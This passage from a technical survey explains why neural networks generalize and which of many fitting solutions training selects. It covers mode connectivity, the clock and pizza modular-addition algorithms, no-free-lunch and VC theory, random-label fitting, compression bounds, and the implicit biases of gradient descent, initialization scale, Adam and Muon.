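But the agreement is uneven. Predictions of common tokens and of function words such as "the" converge well, while those of nouns, verbs and rare tokens remain further apart. On rare tokens, the models differ more at the end of training than at the start. The loss is an average over the data, so it constrains rare cases weakly, and it does not constrain cases that never occur. Fehlauer and colleagues mention a stronger hypothesis from Huh and colleagues (2024), that models of all kinds, including those trained on images and those trained on text, will converge on the same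 internal representations. Their own results do not establish this, and they do not cover models as large as those now in use.

### Paths between solutions

Another way to compare two solutions is to move gradually from one set of weights to the other and record the loss along the way. The solutions are mode-connected if the loss stays low, and separated by a barrier if it rises. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues applied this test to the 100 BERT models from McCoy and colleagues' experiment. Grouping the models by low-loss connections produced essentially the same two groups as separating those that used sentence structure from those that relied on shared words.

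Two networks can behave identically and still have a barrier between them, because they may differ only in the order of their hidden units. Suppose a network adds up two ReLU units with incoming weights 1 and −1, so that it computes the absolute value of x. Halfway along the straight line between this network and a copy with the units swapped, both incoming weights are zero and the network outputs zero for every input. A barrier is therefore weak evidence of a difference in behavior unless the units of the two networks are in matching order. The BERT models all started from the same pretrained weights, so reordered units are an unlikely cause of the barriers between them.

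A low-loss path between two solutions also does not show that they behave alike. In the two-weight network, the zero-loss line joins solutions that give different outputs on the new input (1, 0). Even if reordering the units removed every loss barrier between independently trained networks, the networks could still give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

### Clocks, pizzas and the grain of a difference

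Whether two networks use different mechanisms depends on how finely one describes them. The best-known dispute about this concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 gives 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms. Both first place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" algorithm then adds the two numbers' angles, while the "pizza" algorithm finds the midpoint between their two points and works out which slice of the circle contains it.

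Each algorithm gives every candidate answer c a score, and the highest score wins. If θ is the angle between neighboring numbers, the scores for inputs a and b are:

clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the correct answer, but the extra factor in the pizza score shrinks toward zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

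Zhong and colleagues varied how much a network could use attention. Networks that used little attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and those that used it fully tended to learn the clock algorithm. All the runs they compared reached 100% validation accuracy. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the clock and pizza networks use different algorithms in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They examined whole groups of neurons, including those in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In the supposed clock network, the neurons' inputs formed the same flat disc as in the pizza network, with two dimensions capturing over 99% of the variation. The two designs were also almost indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that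 the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. The original networks did differ measurably, for example in how strongly their scores depended on a − b, but those measurements no longer establish that they used different algorithms.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a description coarse enough to cover both clocks and pizzas. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers, and together the groups clearly favor one. On this account, clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same plan, just as two programs can run the same search with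 different data structures.

A coarse description can also leave out differences that matter. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and changed only how the learning signal was shared among neurons. With the usual method, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, compared with 254 when every neuron received a signal of equal size. The networks learned the same algorithm and their training losses were within a few percent of each other, though test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The spread-out networks were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons, and the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast. The number of neurons in use varied little between seeds, so the difference in that number comes from the learning method rather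 than the random starting weights.

A solution that counts and one that tracks nesting behave differently on unfamiliar strings, and a network that uses 154 neurons responds differently to damage and further training than one that uses 254. Both differences are therefore worth explaining. The question of why training produces a "clock" rather than a "pizza" may have no answer of the same kind, because the two names may describe one solution.

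## Why every learner needs a preference beyond fit

The counting rule and the nesting rule both fit every string of parentheses in Li and colleagues' training set, so fit alone cannot explain which rule a network learned. Researchers call whatever else determines the rule a bias, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and DesJardins quote this standard definition in their survey of how learning systems select their biases.

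The definition covers bad biases as well as good ones, so two questions need separate answers. The selection question is which solution training reaches among those that fit the data. The generalization question is why that solution does well on new inputs. In the parentheses experiment, one-layer networks leaned toward counting, which helps answer the selection question. Whether counting gives the right answer for an unfamiliar string such as `())(` depends on the string's correct label, which was not used in training.

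### No free lunch

A small counting example shows why data alone never settle a generalization. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from whether it is hot, whether it is bright and whether it smells. These three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of bowl. After the taster has tried six, there are four possible combinations of tasty and not tasty for the other two, all consistent with the results so far. Predicting that both will be tasty is right about both bowls in one case, about one bowl in two cases, and about neither in one case. Every other prediction has the same record, so averaged over the four cases, every method is wrong half the time.

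In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result, which became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On his reading, an engineer who trains 20 networks and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out examples has no better formal justification than one who keeps the worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion because the average gives every possible labeling the same weight. This amounts to assuming that the bowls already tasted carry no information about the others, and if that were true, nobody could learn anything. Wolpert gave no good reason for the assumption, and only a weaker result holds without it. Any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well, so every such algorithm has a bias that suits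 some situations and not others.

They add that many standard methods need the user to supply both data and a set of candidate functions, called a model class, which the method searches for the best one. Nobody can prove that the user chose a good class. But for a wide range of classes, one can prove that picking the function with the fewest training errors does nearly as well as picking the best function in the class. This gives a reason to minimize training error rather than maximize it, whichever of these classes the user chose.

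Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a learner cannot get its first bias from experience, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem. In their toy model of evolution, each creature is born with a fixed function that maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range. Each day the creatures are given one number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if all functions were equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will correctly return a new number on the fourth day. Selection has acted only on the responses to 4, 8 and 11, so what the survivors do with any other number depends on the initial population.

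### The classical guarantee

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when success on a sample carries over to new cases. It addresses this question by limiting the model class in advance, and it assumes that the training examples and the new cases are independent random draws from the same source.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a finite class, such as one with 300 rules. Here a rule counts as bad if it is wrong in at least 10% of cases. The probability that a particular bad rule fits 100 random examples perfectly is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The probability that any bad rule in the class does so is therefore below 1%. So with over 99% probability, every rule in the class that fits all 100 examples is right in more than 90% of new cases. For a class of a million rules, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 27 on the probability that some bad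 rule fits, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

For infinite classes, we use another measure of size, called capacity. For yes-or-no labels, it is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane in two have a capacity of three, because they can separate any three points in every way if the points are not in a row, but not any four. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the central theorem, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. By this theorem, enough examples will bring the training error of every function in the class close to its true error, with high probability and whatever the source of the data, if and only if the capacity is finite. A smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee.

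The guarantee covers every function in the class, so it does not matter for generalization which well-fitting function the learner picks. Classical theory could therefore address generalization without explaining which function the learner picks.

It does not guarantee that anything in the class fits. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around at 19. Suppose that the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Two functions that fit are

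f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

At x = 0, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9. f₁ belongs to the class of functions a₁x + a₀, and f₂ belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 19² = 361 members. Someone who chose either class before seeing the data would have the same guarantee, even though the second class looks rigged. If the truth is f₁ or f₂, the class that doesn't contain it will fit most larger samples badly, but the theorem doesn't help us choose between the classes.

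A class of functions that is too small fits even the training data badly (underfitting), while one that is too large fits chance patterns in the sample (overfitting). Engineers looked for a size in between, or used a large class and added a penalty that traded some fit for a simpler function. Such a penalty is called explicit regularization, and weight decay is one example.

### Networks that fit random labels

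Large neural networks did not follow this pattern. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) trained networks of increasing size on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs. The error on test images kept falling after the networks were large enough to fit the training images perfectly. The paper concluded that something other than network size controlled what the networks learned, and suggested an implicit preference for small weights.

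The best-known evidence comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on images with random labels, so that a picture of a ship might be labeled "frog". The networks still learned the training labels almost perfectly, but their accuracy on test images was no better than chance. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also fit the training images but did well on the test images. Network size, training settings and update rule were the same in both cases, so none of these can explain by itself why the networks generalized only with the true labels.

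Training reached functions that fitted labels without any pattern, and a small class of functions could not have fitted such labels. This rules out one defense of the classical account, which was that training might reach only a small part of what a large network can represent, so the class that matters could be small.

Suppose a network can fit random labels, and an engineer trains it on 40,000 images with true labels and 10,000 with labels drawn at random from ten categories. It should fit all 50,000. It would then fit the 40,000 about as well as it would in an ordinary run, but give the wrong category for about nine in ten of the other 10,000. So there are solutions that fit the true labels and generalize badly, and gradient descent can reach them. Yet when gradient descent trains the network on the 40,000 alone, it reaches a solution that does well on the other 10,000.

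Explicit regularization does not explain this. When Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay, dropout and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), the networks generalized only slightly worse. With such methods switched on, most of the networks could still fit random labels closely.

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues connected this behavior with the classical pattern. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as the classical account predicts, until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that size, the test error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this curve double descent and found it in several kinds of model besides neural networks. By Cooper's count, the peak comes where there are about as many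 weights as conditions, which leaves little choice among perfect fits. With more weights, there are more perfect fits to choose from, and generalization depends on which one training selects, because some generalize and others do not.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift among theorists from proving what is possible toward measuring and predicting what networks do during training.

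### Soft preferences and compression

Some researchers think that the older mathematics was adequate all along. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a learner can use an enormous model class if it also has a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for some solutions that does not rule out the others. His main example is a polynomial with many powers of x and a penalty that grows with the power:

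penalty = Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. A polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty can fit pure noise, but it relies mostly on low powers when these are enough.

A version with only two data points shows how the preference works. Every curve ax + (1 − a)x² passes through both points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). With γ = 10, the penalty is 10a² + 100(1 − a)², which is lowest at a = 10/11. That curve is nearly straight and predicts 2.18 at x = 2. Swapping the strengths of the two penalties moves the minimum to a = 1/11 and the prediction to 3.82. In each case the penalty determines which curve is selected. Which curve generalizes better depends on whether later points lie near y = x or near y = x².

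The penalty in this example is part of the objective, whereas a neural network's preferences are often implicit. Wilson acknowledges this difference but thinks large networks have a similar preference, mainly because solutions that generalize take up much more of weight space than solutions that do not. He thinks the training algorithm's biases help but are not necessary.

For the generalization question he relies on bounds that depend on the particular function that training selected. If errors are measured as a share of cases, one such bound is

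true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of examples, and P(h) is a weight assigned to the function h before anyone sees the data. The weights sum to at most 1. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. One way to assign the weights is to fix a code for describing functions, in which no description is the beginning of another, and give a function with a k-bit description the weight 2⁻ᵏ.

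Consider a network that fits 50,000 labeled images perfectly, with δ = 0.05. If the code describes the network in 1,400 bits, its true error is at most about 10%. At 14,000 bits, the bound rises to 31%. Now suppose the labels are drawn at random from ten categories. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the images, so nearly all of them take about 166,000 bits to describe, and the bound exceeds 100%. Unlike capacity, the bound can therefore distinguish real labels from random ones. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used this approach to bound the error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%, with 95% confidence, on a standard set of photographs in ten categories.

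### Whether "simple" explains anything

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn think that such accounts leave an explanatory gap. The older and newer explanations of generalization both appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. But the classical theorem concerns the simplicity of a class of functions, meaning its low capacity. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of a single function, such as its smoothness, small weights or short description, and the three know of no comparable theorem connecting this to generalization. They argue that the newer explanations rely on the word "simplicity" where the older ones relied on the theorem, which hides a substantial assumption about which functions are good.

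A simple class can have complicated members. In the calculation with 300 rules, only the number of rules mattered, so the guarantee would have been the same if each rule had taken a thousand pages to write down.

The simplicity of a single function also depends on the language used to describe it. In the two-weight network, if simplicity means the smallest sum of squared weights, the simplest solution is x1 + x2. If we write the first weight as 2u, the same measure adds the squares of u and w2, and the simplest solution becomes 1.6x1 + 0.4x2.

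Counting adjustable numbers does not avoid the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable number, α. Changing α can produce any pattern of positive and negative values at any number of suitably placed points, so this class has infinite capacity. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference at all can count as a preference for simplicity, because one can always design a code that gives the favored functions the shortest descriptions.

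Wilson's bound is the obvious reply, since it applies to a single function. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bound gives a useful limit only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the learning problem. The form of the bound supports them, because a code that gave short descriptions to jagged functions and long ones to smooth functions would satisfy the same theorem. At most 2¹⁴⁰⁰ functions can have descriptions of 1,400 bits or fewer, so a function with such a description belongs to a limited class that the code fixed in advance. This argument is close to the classical one about counting rules, and it gives no special status to functions people would ordinarily call simple.

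Wilson still has a good point. An engineer can measure the length of a trained network's description. Once the code is fixed and the length is measured, the guarantee for that network does not require the further assumption that the world is simple. The guarantee does not explain why real labels, unlike random ones, allow a fit with a short description, or why training finds such a fit when fits with longer descriptions are available.

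### Where the match with the data could come from

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to close the gap without endorsing any of them. One is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too sweeping to explain much. The success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but using the world's simplicity to explain that success would require independent evidence for it.

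People may also make data simple when they collect, sort and standardize them. A set of photographs sorted into ten categories is partly a human product, even if nobody tells the network which patterns to look for. This explanation is less convincing for internet text, which developers gather in bulk with much less sorting.

Ebtekar and colleagues try to avoid an absolute notion of simplicity. They start from Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones, and they let the programs draw on all the information the learner already has. This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, since the programs can use any language the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do much better only if its code contains additional information about the data.

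But no computer can carry out the method. Sterkenburg (2026) explains why in *Solomonoff Induction*, using an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable method of predicting a sequence of zeros and ones, we can build a computable sequence that the method never learns to predict, by always choosing a next digit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. Real learning methods therefore cannot be universal in the sense of learning to predict every computable sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues offer their method as an ideal that AI systems may roughly approximate.

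The most modest approach is to explain generalization one domain at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, whose work Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, argue that networks succeed on photographs because natural images have particular statistical regularities that networks are well suited to exploit. This approach gives up the generality of the classical theorem, but researchers can check its claims against the data. It also allows for domains where networks generalize poorly. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of standard ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but a poor match for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. The same preference can therefore guide selection in both domains but lead to good generalization in only one.

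## How gradient descent and the scale of initialization pick a solution

For a few simple models, we can calculate exactly which of the perfect fits training reaches. As in the two-weight example, the fit it reaches depends on the starting weights, how the function depends on the weights, and the update rule, or optimizer. Theorists call this bias toward certain solutions implicit regularization because it comes from the training procedure rather than from a penalty in the loss.

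### Linear regression

A linear model that outputs b1x1 + b2x2 and has one training example, the input (2, 1) with the answer 2, fits perfectly whenever 2b1 + b2 = 2. With squared error, the slope for each weight is proportional to the model's error times that weight's input, so each step of gradient descent moves the weights by a multiple of (2, 1). A run from (0, 0) therefore stays on the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1) and ends at (0.8, 0.4). A run from (0, 1) ends at a different solution, (0.4, 1.2).

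With more examples, each step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction perpendicular to all of them. Any other perfect fit differs from the endpoint by such a perpendicular vector, so by Pythagoras it lies farther from the starting point. For instance, (1, 0) is the sum of (0.8, 0.4) and the perpendicular vector (0.2, −0.4), so its squared length is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Gradient descent therefore reaches the solution nearest to its starting point. From zero, this is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights).

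Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) give a short proof in *Compressive Sensing* that splits the weights into two parts. The part in the span of the training inputs converges exponentially fast to the least-norm solution, and the perpendicular part keeps its starting value. The earlier two-weight example, in which w1 − w2 never changed, is a special case.

The result holds for any model that is linear in its weights, as long as the learning rate is small enough for training to converge. It also holds with mini-batches and with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. But the proof assumes that each example always moves the weights along the same line, and in a deep network that line changes as the weights change.

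### Classification and the maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on a loss that never reaches zero. Suppose each example has the label +1 or −1, and define the margin as the label times the model's output, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−margin)). If a linear model classifies every example correctly, doubling its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. The loss therefore approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. The predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights, so the question is which direction training selects.

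Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent tends to the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible when the weights have length 1. In one of their test cases, the examples that determine this direction are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), labeled +1, and their negatives, labeled −1. The weights (1, 0) classify all four correctly, with a smallest margin of 0.5. Weights of length 1 in the direction (1, 1) give all four a margin of 1.41.

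Gradient descent finds this direction because an example's influence on each step shrinks like e^(−margin). An example with a margin of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as an equally long one with a margin of 20. Late in training, the steps are therefore almost entirely combinations of the examples with the smallest margins, which determine the maximum-margin direction.

In linear regression the starting weights permanently affect the outcome, but here they have no effect on the final direction. They can still affect the direction for a very long time during training. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about 1,000 and the distance by a factor of about two.

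Training on a single example, (2, 1) with the label +1, shows how much this can matter. Every step is again a multiple of (2, 1), which is also the maximum-margin direction. When the margin reaches 20, a run from (0, 0) has the weights (8, 4), and a run from (−2, 4), where the margin also starts at 0, has the weights (6, 8). Both have a loss of about two billionths, but on the new input (1, −1) the first outputs 4 and the second −2, so they assign it to opposite classes. The second run's output on this input becomes positive only when its margin passes 30, which takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching 20. So the theorem does not reliably predict the solution of a run that stops earlier, even when the loss is already tiny.

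Soudry and colleagues saw similar slow changes when they trained an image classifier on small photographs in ten categories. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the error rate on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory predicts this rise, because growing weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes.

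The theorem applies to linear classifiers trained with a small learning rate on data that some linear classifier can fit perfectly, using a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. Soudry and colleagues cite later work showing that losses with heavier, polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum margin. They extended their result to deep ReLU networks only when a single layer is trained and the units have stopped switching on and off.

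Later work covers training in all layers. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) recounts a result by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li on homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Lyu and Li proved that any direction in which the weights settle satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. A solution can meet these conditions without having the largest margin, just as a slope can be zero at a peak that is not the highest. Even if training finds the largest margin, a nonlinear network can have many solutions that share it, and Soudry and colleagues expect further biases to select among them.

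### The scale of the starting weights

In the linear model, starting at zero always leads to (0.8, 0.4). Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a network that represents the same linear functions in a different way. In this diagonal linear network, each input has two weights, u and v, and the effective weight on input i is

bᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

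All the u's and v's start at the same positive number α, the initialization scale, so every bᵢ starts at zero whatever α is. Networks with different values of α therefore start as the same function with the same loss, and any difference between them at the end of training must come from α.

Woodworth and colleagues analyze gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to bᵢ, then the slopes for uᵢ and vᵢ are 2uᵢgᵢ and −2vᵢgᵢ. Each weight therefore changes at a rate proportional to its own size, and one member of each pair grows while the other shrinks. Their product stays at α², and solving the equations gives

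bᵢ = 2α² sinh(sᵢ)

where sinh(s) = (eˢ − e⁻ˢ)/2, and sᵢ is −4 times the total of gᵢ over the course of training. For the single example (2, 1) with the answer 2, the first slope is always twice the second, so

b1 = 2α² sinh(2s) and b2 = 2α² sinh(s)

Training increases s from zero until 2b1 + b2 = 2. The ratio of b1 to b2 is 2 cosh(s), where cosh(s) = (eˢ + e⁻ˢ)/2, so the ratio starts at 2 and increases with s. If α is large, a tiny s fits the example, and the ratio stays near 2. If α is small, s has to become large, so b1 ends up many times bigger than b2.

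| α | Function learned | Output on (0, 1) | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800x1 + 0.400x2 | 0.400 | 1.200 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.803x1 + 0.394x2 | 0.394 | 1.197 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 0.952x1 + 0.097x2 | 0.097 | 1.048 | 0.915 |
| 0.01 | 0.995x1 + 0.010x2 | 0.010 | 1.005 | 0.990 |

All four networks fit the training example perfectly. As α increases, the solution approaches (0.8, 0.4), which has the smallest sum of squares of any perfect fit. As α decreases, it approaches (1, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute values.

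For any number of examples, Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimizes

Q(b) = α² Σ q(bᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

When α is large, z is close to zero and q(z) is about z²/4, so minimizing Q amounts to minimizing the Euclidean norm. When α is small, q(z) is about |z| log|z|. The logarithm is nearly the same for all effective weights of ordinary size, so minimizing Q amounts to minimizing the sum of their absolute values. Minimizing this sum tends to give sparse solutions, in which many effective weights are zero.

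The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter, unless α is too small. Suppose the u and v for the second input start twice as large as those for the first. In the limit of large α, training now selects (0.5, 1), so the output on (0, 1) rises from 0.4 to 1. In the limit of small α, it still selects (1, 0).

In linear regression, gradient flow reaches the perfect fit whose parameters are nearest to where they started. Woodworth and colleagues calculated which solution the same rule would select for this network, measuring distance in the u's and v's. The rule agrees with gradient flow in both limits but not in between, and it approaches the sparse limit at much larger values of α than gradient flow does.

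### How small the start has to be

The network's preference for sparse solutions can greatly affect generalization. Suppose only r of d possible inputs affect the right answers. With random inputs, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values can generalize well with on the order of r log d examples, whereas the solution with the least Euclidean norm needs on the order of d. If r is 10 and d is 10,000, r log d is only about 92. However, training moves slowly when it starts near zero, because all the slopes vanish when every u and v is zero.

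Woodworth and colleagues' guarantee of a nearly sparsest fit required exponentially small starting weights. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, found the exact rate at which the selected solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, provided that only one solution has the smallest sum. The distance between the two solutions shrinks in proportion to α^(2(1−ρ)), where α is defined as in Woodworth and colleagues' paper and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. Matt and Stöger use α for the starting value of u², so their α is the square of the one used here.

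In the example, ρ is 1/2 because, along the line of perfect fits from (1, 0), each unit added to the second weight takes half a unit off the first. If it took off nearly a whole unit, ρ would be close to 1, many solutions would have almost the same sum of absolute values, and α would have to be far smaller to separate them. With ρ = 1/2, the distance is proportional to α, so the second weight in the table falls from 0.097 to 0.010 when α falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Matt and Stöger also proved a matching lower bound, so the rate cannot be faster.

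In deeper networks, the preference for sparse solutions appears at larger initialization scales. If the effective weights are uᴰ − vᴰ with D of at least 3, the distance shrinks in proportion to αᴰ, whatever ρ is. In the example, starting weights of 0.1 lead to about (0.997, 0.006) for D = 3 and (0.952, 0.097) for D = 2. Matt and Stöger also ran experiments with 60 measurements and 300 unknown weights, five of them nonzero. With a little noise in the measurements, ρ was close to 1, and the two-layer network was less accurate than directly minimizing the absolute values, even when u² started at one ten-millionth. Deeper networks matched the accuracy of direct minimization from much larger starting values.

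### Lazy and rich training

The two ends of the table are instances of a distinction that applies to neural networks in general. Close to its starting weights, any smooth network behaves like a linear model:

output ≈ starting output + Σ (slope of the output for weight j at the start) × (change in weight j)

The slopes in this formula are the model's features, the quantities it computes from an input and then adds up. If training fits the data before the weights move far enough to change the slopes noticeably, the approximation holds throughout training. In this lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, the features stay as they were at the start, and training changes only how the model combines them. For squared error, the result from linear regression then applies, so training finds the fit that needs the smallest change in the weights. In the rich regime, the features themselves change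 to suit the data.

The diagonal network's slopes are 2uᵢxᵢ and −2vᵢxᵢ, so its features change in proportion to its weights. With α = 10, the weight u₁ grows from 10 to 10.02, or 0.2%. With α = 0.1, it grows from 0.1 to 0.98, while u₂ reaches only 0.31. The network is then about three times as responsive to changes in u₁ as to changes in u₂ for inputs of equal size. The gap arises because a weight's rate of change is proportional to its size, so a weight that gets ahead early grows even faster. For the same reason, effective weights near zero tend to stay there unless the data keep pushing them away, as Zhao describes.

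Width can make training lazy even when each starting weight is small. Woodworth and colleagues analyzed a version in which each input has k pairs of weights that multiply each other, with random starting values of typical size α. As k grows very large, the selected solution depends on α²k, so quadrupling the number of pairs has the same effect as doubling the size of the starting weights. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, the usual initializations put the networks right at the edge of the lazy regime. Real training may therefore lie between the two limits, where the details of the initialization still affect the outcome.

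The exact formulas do not carry over to realistic networks. Even a linear network with full weight matrices is harder to analyze, because its matrices do not commute (AB and BA can differ). Theorists conjectured that such networks, if initialized with very small weights, would minimize the sum of the singular values, which is the matrix version of minimizing absolute values. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Zhao reports that the conjecture is false in general, since gradient flow sometimes finds a matrix of lower rank than the one with the smallest sum. Chou and colleagues do not expect that a single minimized quantity can always describe which solution training selects in nonlinear networks with many layers.

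### Changing the optimizer

Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks, keeps running averages of each weight's slope and squared slope. It sets the size of each step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. For the single example (2, 1), the slope for the first weight is always twice the slope for the second, and the division cancels that factor of two, so both weights move by the same amount at every step. If the linear model starts at zero and the right answer is 2, Adam ends at weights (0.67, 0.67) and gradient descent ends at (0.8, 0.4). On the input (0, 1), the Adam solution outputs 0.67 and the gradient descent solution outputs 0.4.

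In classification, the same effect changes which margin training maximizes. Adam tends to the direction with the largest margin when the size of the weights is measured by their largest absolute value rather than their Euclidean length. For the example (2, 1) with the label +1, Adam tends to (1, 1) and gradient descent tends to (2, 1). The two classifiers disagree on the input (1, −1.5), where weights of (2, 1) give 0.5 and weights of (1, 1) give −0.5. Earlier papers proved the result for Adam on linear classifiers with two classes, and *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) extended it to more than two.

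Gronich and Vardi extended the result again, to homogeneous networks with smooth activation functions such as the square of a ReLU. They assume infinitely small steps, a learning rate that decreases over time, and weights whose direction converges. Like Lyu and Li, they conclude that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, which does not guarantee that the margin is the largest possible.

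These results also leave out a small constant that Adam adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. As the slopes shrink toward zero, the constant eventually makes up most of the divisor, so Adam divides every slope by nearly the same number and its steps become nearly proportional to those of gradient descent. An analysis that includes the constant and assumes training continues forever therefore finds the same margin as for gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi argue that this misrepresents practice, where the constant is usually negligible throughout training. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) supports them for linear classifiers trained on all the data at once. When Adam's steps start to resemble those of gradient descent, the classifier still has nearly the largest margin by Adam's measure. The paper leaves neural networks and mini-batches for future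 work.

Using mini-batches can also change which solution Adam reaches, though it doesn't change which one gradient descent reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data on which Adam provably reaches the maximum Euclidean margin if it uses one example at a time, and the maximum ℓ∞ margin if it uses all the examples together. Knowing that a network was trained with Adam is therefore not enough to predict the solution.

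Muon, a newer optimizer for large language models, poses a similar problem. In its ideal form, it takes the gradient of a whole weight matrix, keeps its singular directions, and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. For example, a diagonal gradient matrix with entries 2 and 1 becomes one with entries 1 and 1. This ideal version maximizes a margin that measures the size of a matrix by its largest singular value.

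In practice, Muon approximates this step by dividing the slopes by their overall size plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, then applying a polynomial five times to bring the singular values close to 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that for linear classifiers this version ends at the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent. Once the slopes are far smaller than the constant, the matrix that enters the polynomial is nearly zero. The polynomial then multiplies every singular value by about the same factor, roughly 485 after five rounds, so their ratios barely change. In the diagonal example, the entries of the final classifier keep the ratio 2 to 1, whereas ideal Muon would make them equal.

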